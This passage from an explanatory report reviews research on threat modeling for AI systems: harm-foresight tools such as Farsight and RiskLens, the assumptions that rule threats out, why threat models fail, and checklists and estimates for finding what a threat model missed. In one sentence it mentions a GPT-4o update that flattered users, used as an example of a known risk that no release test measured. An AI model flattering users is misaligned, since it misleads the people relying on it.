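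The test's one serious weakness is that Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. A tool could cover all 70 flaws by listing thousands of threats. They argue, correctly, that a threat can be worth listing even if the program has no matching flaw, but somebody would still have to read the whole list. GPT-5 might also have seen descriptions of the two programs during training, though the researchers changed the programs' names to reduce that risk.

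All 70 flaws were security weaknesses. A customer whom the bank's assistant misleads without any attack would not have affected either tool's score.

### Tools for foreseeing harm to people

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. The tool compares a prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows the most similar ones. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, whom it could affect and how it could harm them, and the developer can edit these suggestions.

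The designers first tested their ideas on a small group of people who write prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI had ever thought about harms while writing a prompt. A software engineer in the group admitted to using compliance checklists only when forced to. Six people are too few to give a reliable rate, but their answers suggest that a separate form on the company's website would do little good.

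The designers then studied 42 employees of a large American technology company, examining how well they could identify harms while prototyping and how useful they found Farsight compared with existing resources. People can get better at naming possible harms without getting better at predicting which ones will happen, and a study of prototypes can't distinguish the two.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) builds on Farsight and on AHA!, a tool that uses language models to generate examples of how an AI system could harm different people. The new tool takes a description of a product, selects the most relevant of 2,034 past incidents, writes scenarios for the product, rates the risks and suggests what to do about them.

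Twenty-one graduate students and researchers drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, which included completeness, feasibility and their own confidence. Several said that real incidents gave them a better basis for their ratings than gut feeling. Nobody else rated the plans, and people who have just spent up to two hours improving a plan will probably think it is better. The study also had no control group.

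Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens's choice of incidents separately. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, to compare RiskLens's choices with those of a simple text search, and it rated RiskLens's choices better in 212 of 246 cases (86%). This test was not fully independent, because GPT-4o had also supplied the scores that the researchers used to train RiskLens's ranking. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 cases and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings in 86% of them.

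In another test, on products from the 20 months after the ranking's training data ended, GPT-4o preferred the ranking in 128 of 150 cases. This shows that the ranking still selects relevant incidents for newer products, but not that it predicts harm, because nobody checked whether those products went on to harm anyone.

The makers of Farsight and RiskLens did not check the predicted harms against what happened after release. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) could not do so either, because the systems in its classroom study were hypothetical. Each team filled in one of three well-known impact assessment forms for either a general video chatbot or one that interviewed job applicants. The paper concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms, but noted that few people had tested them.

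*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) suggests a way to make the comparison. It applies the same labels, including the type of harm and who suffers it, to passages in companies' disclosures and to 1,901 AI incidents, so the risks that companies name can be compared with the harms on record. A company's disclosure is much broader than a threat model for one product, and an incident may involve another company's system. But the filter's operator could label its own predictions and its users' complaints in the same way, and after a year see which kinds of harm it had failed to predict.

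### Assumptions that rule threats out

A threat model can omit a threat because nobody thought of it or because somebody assumed it couldn't happen. For example, a team that assumes the company stores its encryption keys safely can exclude every threat that depends on stealing one. Researchers collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of a service that delivers invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five. About 59% of the assumptions excluded threats, including 28 of the experts' 38.

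Teams have to exclude some threats or they would never finish, so they make assumptions about the system. But only about 30% of the assumptions came with an explanation of how they affected the list of threats. If a team assumes that keys are stored securely and a colleague later finds them in a shared folder, the colleague may not be able to tell which threats to put back.

The researchers also judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and about a quarter of the students had made at least one of these. One student wrote that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports showed who had read a document. The researchers counted only clear mistakes and didn't measure how many real threats the students missed because of them. The students had only two and a half hours, which probably encouraged them to rule out threats, but working teams are also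 short of time.

Something similar happened to the vehicle experts. In several places where the top-ranked team found a real threat, the second team found nothing. The second team wrote in one note, "Repudiation is not a problem." It had also agreed on some assumptions without writing them down.

An assumption can just as easily lead a team to miss harm to people. If the filter's team assumes people will report wrongful blocks, it will overlook employees who prefer to keep quiet and shop owners who have no way to complain.

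### Other ways a threat model fails

Even a good list of threats doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In New York, the organization's leaders judged nine of the 25 plans too vague to carry out immediately. One security analyst had written "Better change control" without saying what should change. Of the five people who hadn't taken up the method after 30 days, four said they were too busy with urgent work.

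The rest of the organization did act, possibly because six participants had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent tasks within a week of the sessions. Staff worked through the tasks in two-week periods. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study wanted something similar when they asked for a link to their task tracker. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows what can happen without a way to turn concerns into tasks, since staff had discussed the risk but no release test measured it.

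Missing skills are another common explanation. Mbaka and Tuma cite interviews in which software organizations said their developers lacked the expertise for threat modeling, and a 2019 estimate that the United States was short of about 314,000 security professionals. The students studied by Scandariato and colleagues made the most mistakes with repudiation, apparently because they didn't understand it. But Stevens and colleagues found that the accuracy of results didn't depend on participants' job, education or years of experience, though with 25 people they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, their participants were analyzing systems they worked with every day, which may make up for a lack of security training.

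Demand for threat modeling seems to be growing. Mbaka and Tuma mention an industry survey of 128 organizations that found an increase of more than 65% in this kind of analysis. The survey covered software in general, so it doesn't show how many teams model threats to their AI systems, or how many look for harm to people.

A company can easily fail to give anyone the job of finding harm to people. The evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers measured how often this happens. But the prompt writers who had never thought about harms presumably didn't consider looking for them part of their work. A security engineer may leave wrongful blocks to the data scientists, who may assume that measuring the false positive rate is enough, so the shop owner can be overlooked even if neither is careless.

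A threat model can also go out of date without anyone noticing. About 65% of the 640 assumptions referred to a particular part of the system's diagram, so changing that part could make them false. Before the training in New York, one participant complained that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment". Afterwards, seven people said they assessed risks continually. Most had previously done so only at audits or when the city approved a new technology. Nobody has measured how quickly a threat model for an AI system goes out of date, but if the operator retrains a classifier every month, each retraining could make the threat model outdated.

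### Checks for a finished threat model

A reviewer can find many of these faults in an afternoon, even without knowing the system well. The last column shows what might turn up in a threat model for the web filter.

| What to check | How to check it | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model covers attacks on the system and harm to people | Count the entries that need no attacker, and the people named who aren't customers | Forty attacks and one line reading "false positives" |
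| Each finding has an owner | Pick five findings and ask the person named what they have done | The owner is "the AI team", or has since left the company |
| Each finding is specific | Ask an engineer who wasn't at the meeting to explain how the harm would happen | "The classifier could be biased" |
| Someone has tested the assumptions | Take the assumptions that exclude the most threats and ask for evidence | "The supplier checks every address", which nobody has asked the supplier |
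| The model matches the current system | Compare its date and diagram with the latest release | The suspension rule isn't on the diagram |
| Tests and incidents lead to changes | Follow three recent complaints and one failed test back to the model | Staff closed the complaints and changed nothing |

The reviewer should spend the most time on the assumptions, because one false assumption can hide many threats. For each assumption, the team should record which threats it excludes, who will check it, and when. If the only evidence for an assumption is that nobody has complained, the reviewer should ask whether the people affected are able to complain.

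These checks won't show how much the list leaves out. For a rough idea, two people can each make a list without seeing the other's. If one finds *a* real threats, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are on both lists, then:

estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

Ecologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method can estimate the number of threats. The vehicle experts' teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six in common, which gives an estimate of 26. Together they found 19, so they may have missed about seven. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the obvious threats, and too high if they look in different places, as these two partly did. Even so, a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking.

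Once the system is running, the operator can compare the threat model with what actually goes wrong. Suppose the filter's operator confirms 50 separate problems in six months, from tests, complaints and attacks. It could sort them like this:

| Where the problem stood in the threat model | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, with a remedy | 20 | Find out why the remedy failed or came too late |
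| Listed, and accepted as a remaining risk | 10 | Check whether the harm is larger than the team expected |
| Ruled out by an assumption | 12 | Correct the assumption, and reconsider everything else it excluded |
| Not there at all | 8 | Add it, and work out which question would have found it |

The team had listed 30 of the 50 problems, or 60%. This figure is worth tracking over time, but it covers only problems that somebody noticed. The operator should also have people review a random sample of blocked pages every month, including pages nobody has complained about.
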